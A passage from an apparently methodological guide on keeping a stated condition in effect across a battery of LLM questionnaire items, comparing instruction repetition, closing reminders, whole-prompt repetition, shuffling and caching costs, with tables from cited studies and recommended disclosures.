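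The researcher can test for this by putting only Dana's question in a prompt, below one, two, five or forty copies of the heading. If the answers change with the number of copies, repetition is making the model give the heading more weight.

### A closing reminder

A single reminder after the last item adds less text than forty copies of the condition, but when Mittal added one and changed nothing else, compliance rose by only a few points. Lavrenko (2026) ran a larger test in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, using seven models and 300 medical multiple-choice questions.

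The instruction told the model to write eight headed sections, from the facts of the case to a final answer, and not to choose an answer before the third section. Lavrenko put the instruction in the system message, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of these. A program then ran eight checks on each response.

| Where the instruction appeared | Passed all eight checks (%) | Correct final answer (%) |
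|---|---|---|
| System message | 88.8 | 60.4 |
| Before the question | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| After the question | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| System message and before | 91.5 | 60.3 |
| System message and after | 94.5 | 60.6 |
| Before and after | 93.5 | 59.7 |
| All three | 93.2 | 60.1 |

Two copies averaged 93.2%, compared with 90.2% for one, and a third copy added nothing. The reminder after the question helped most when the first copy was in the system message, adding 5.7 points. It added only 0.9 points when the first copy was just before the question. A single copy did worse after the question than before it, so the table doesn't support a general rule of putting instructions last.

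Repeating the instruction made responses look more like what it asked for, but it also led models to break the rule against choosing an answer too early more often. They did so in 1.5% of responses with one copy of the instruction, 2.3% with two and 3.1% with three.

The gain may also matter little to a human reader. Lavrenko judged 30 pairs in which the program had preferred the response with the extra copy, without knowing which response that was. He agreed with the program on 10 pairs and saw no difference in the other 20. Beforehand, he had set a standard of 28 agreements.

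Accuracy was 60.21% with both one copy and two, but some answers changed. Of the 2,100 combinations of model and question, 170 had more correct answers with two copies and 171 had more with one. A reminder can therefore alter individual verdicts without changing the average, much as replacing the other items in a batch can.

These prompts contained one question each, so even the first copy was close to the answer, and the results only show what a second copy does at short range. The researcher would have to run her own "top and end" arm to learn whether a reminder after forty items can restore a heading whose effect has weakened.

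### Repeating the whole prompt

A more drastic remedy is to send the entire prompt twice in one message, so that the model has the whole first copy in context when it processes even the opening words of the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*.

When models answered without written reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10%, but chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between better and worse. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops gave no improvement, so the extra length didn't cause the gains.

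The largest gains came on tasks designed to suit the method. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly gave the 25th name in a list of 50 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% of the time with two. The list came before the question, so the model first processed the names without having seen the question. When models reasoned step by step, repetition improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in one and made no clear difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that models which reason often restate the question anyway.

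Later work found smaller gains. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%. The model's score rose about three points on school maths but fell two on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Appending only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict raised the average to 68.3%.

In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on questions about images. Repeating both the image and the question raised every model's average score, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Repeating only the question raised the open models' scores by 0.3 points on average, and that gain was larger when models answered directly than when they could reason first. *Asking Again and Again* (2024), an earlier study of reading comprehension, repeated the question up to five times and found no significant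 improvement in five models.

None of these tests measures whether a model keeps applying a condition, and repetition would probably help less in the questionnaire. The heading comes before the items, so the model can already use it when processing each item in the first copy. The second copy also doesn't bring the heading closer to the verdicts, because the same forty questions still follow it. In the simple calculation of dilution, repetition doubles both the heading and everything that competes with it, so the heading's share of attention stays at 24%. Repeating only the heading at the end would shorten its distance from the verdicts.

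### Shuffling the items

Shuffling doesn't help a model keep a condition. It spreads the loss evenly, so that no item suffers from always coming late.

Suppose r falls steadily from 0.95 at the start of a battery to 0.70 at the end, with p1 at 0.10 and p0 at 0.60 for every item. In a fixed order, the first item would have an observed rate of 12.5% and the last 25%, although the model treats them the same when it applies the heading. With a new random order in each run, every item would average 18.75%. This would remove the false difference between items but leave every item 8.75 percentage points above the true 10%.

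Shuffling the items is still worthwhile because it keeps the effect of a late position from being mistaken for difficulty. However, Xie and Alanwar found that a majority vote over several orders helps less than one might hope.

### What forty prompts cost

If each single-item prompt needs a 400-token opening for the instructions, answer format and heading, forty separate prompts use 16,000 tokens on openings.

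Many providers charge less for text that a prompt shares with a recent one, because they can store, or cache, the results of processing it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the first opening costs 400 tokens and the other 39 cost the equivalent of 40 each:

400 + 39 × 400 × 0.1 = 1,960

The next table adds the questions themselves, at about 1,300 tokens for all forty, and assumes that the heading is 20 tokens long.

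| Arrangement | Input cost, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| One battery, heading at the top | 1,700 |
| One battery with a closing reminder | 1,720 |
| One battery, heading repeated above each item | 2,500 |
| One battery, whole prompt sent twice | 3,400 |
| Forty prompts with caching | 3,260 |
| Forty prompts without caching | 17,300 |

With caching, forty separate prompts cost slightly less than twice as much as a single battery. Without it, they cost ten times as much as the battery. Caching saves money only if the opening is identical in every prompt and comes before the question. An opening as short as 400 tokens may not qualify, and storing it may cost extra, so the researcher should check her provider's terms.

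Sending forty items one at a time costs little even without caching, so it is the sensible default. A million items would cost far more, so a researcher could run them in batteries and also send a random few hundred alone, once with the condition beside the item and once without it. That sample would give her p1 and p0, and she could then estimate the average r from the battery's rate on the same items.

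### What to disclose

A reader can judge whether a condition stayed in effect only if the report describes how the researcher gave it to the model. The four disclosures below cover most of what the reader needs, illustrated with invented entries for the questionnaire.

| Disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact placement | Heading once, in the user message, directly above item 1; no reminder; full prompt in the appendix |
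| Items per prompt | 40, in a new random order for each of 200 runs; written reasoning off |
| Retention by slot | 0.97 in slots 1–10, 0.90 in 11–20, 0.81 in 21–30, 0.72 in 31–40, with both condition effects and their intervals |
| Agreement with single-item administration | Verdicts differed on 14% of discriminating items; two single-item runs differed on 4% |

"We told the model to assume that the customers knew" doesn't specify exactly where the condition appeared in the prompt. The audit of SycEval needed the benchmark's templates word for word, because the naming problem would not have been visible in a summary.

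Measuring retention requires discriminating items at every slot, and the report should include the number of these items. An average over the whole battery isn't enough, because in the example the average of 0.85 hides the fall to 0.72.

Researchers should compare the agreement figure with the agreement between two single-item runs, because some verdicts change for reasons researchers can't control. They should also report the direction of the changes. Suppose the heading makes "no" the right answer for the items that changed. If the 14% consists of 12% that went from "no" to "yes" in the battery and 2% that went the other way, the pattern fits a lost premise. If 7% went in each direction, neighbouring items or chance would be more likely explanations, and the overall rate of "yes" answers would be the same in both formats.
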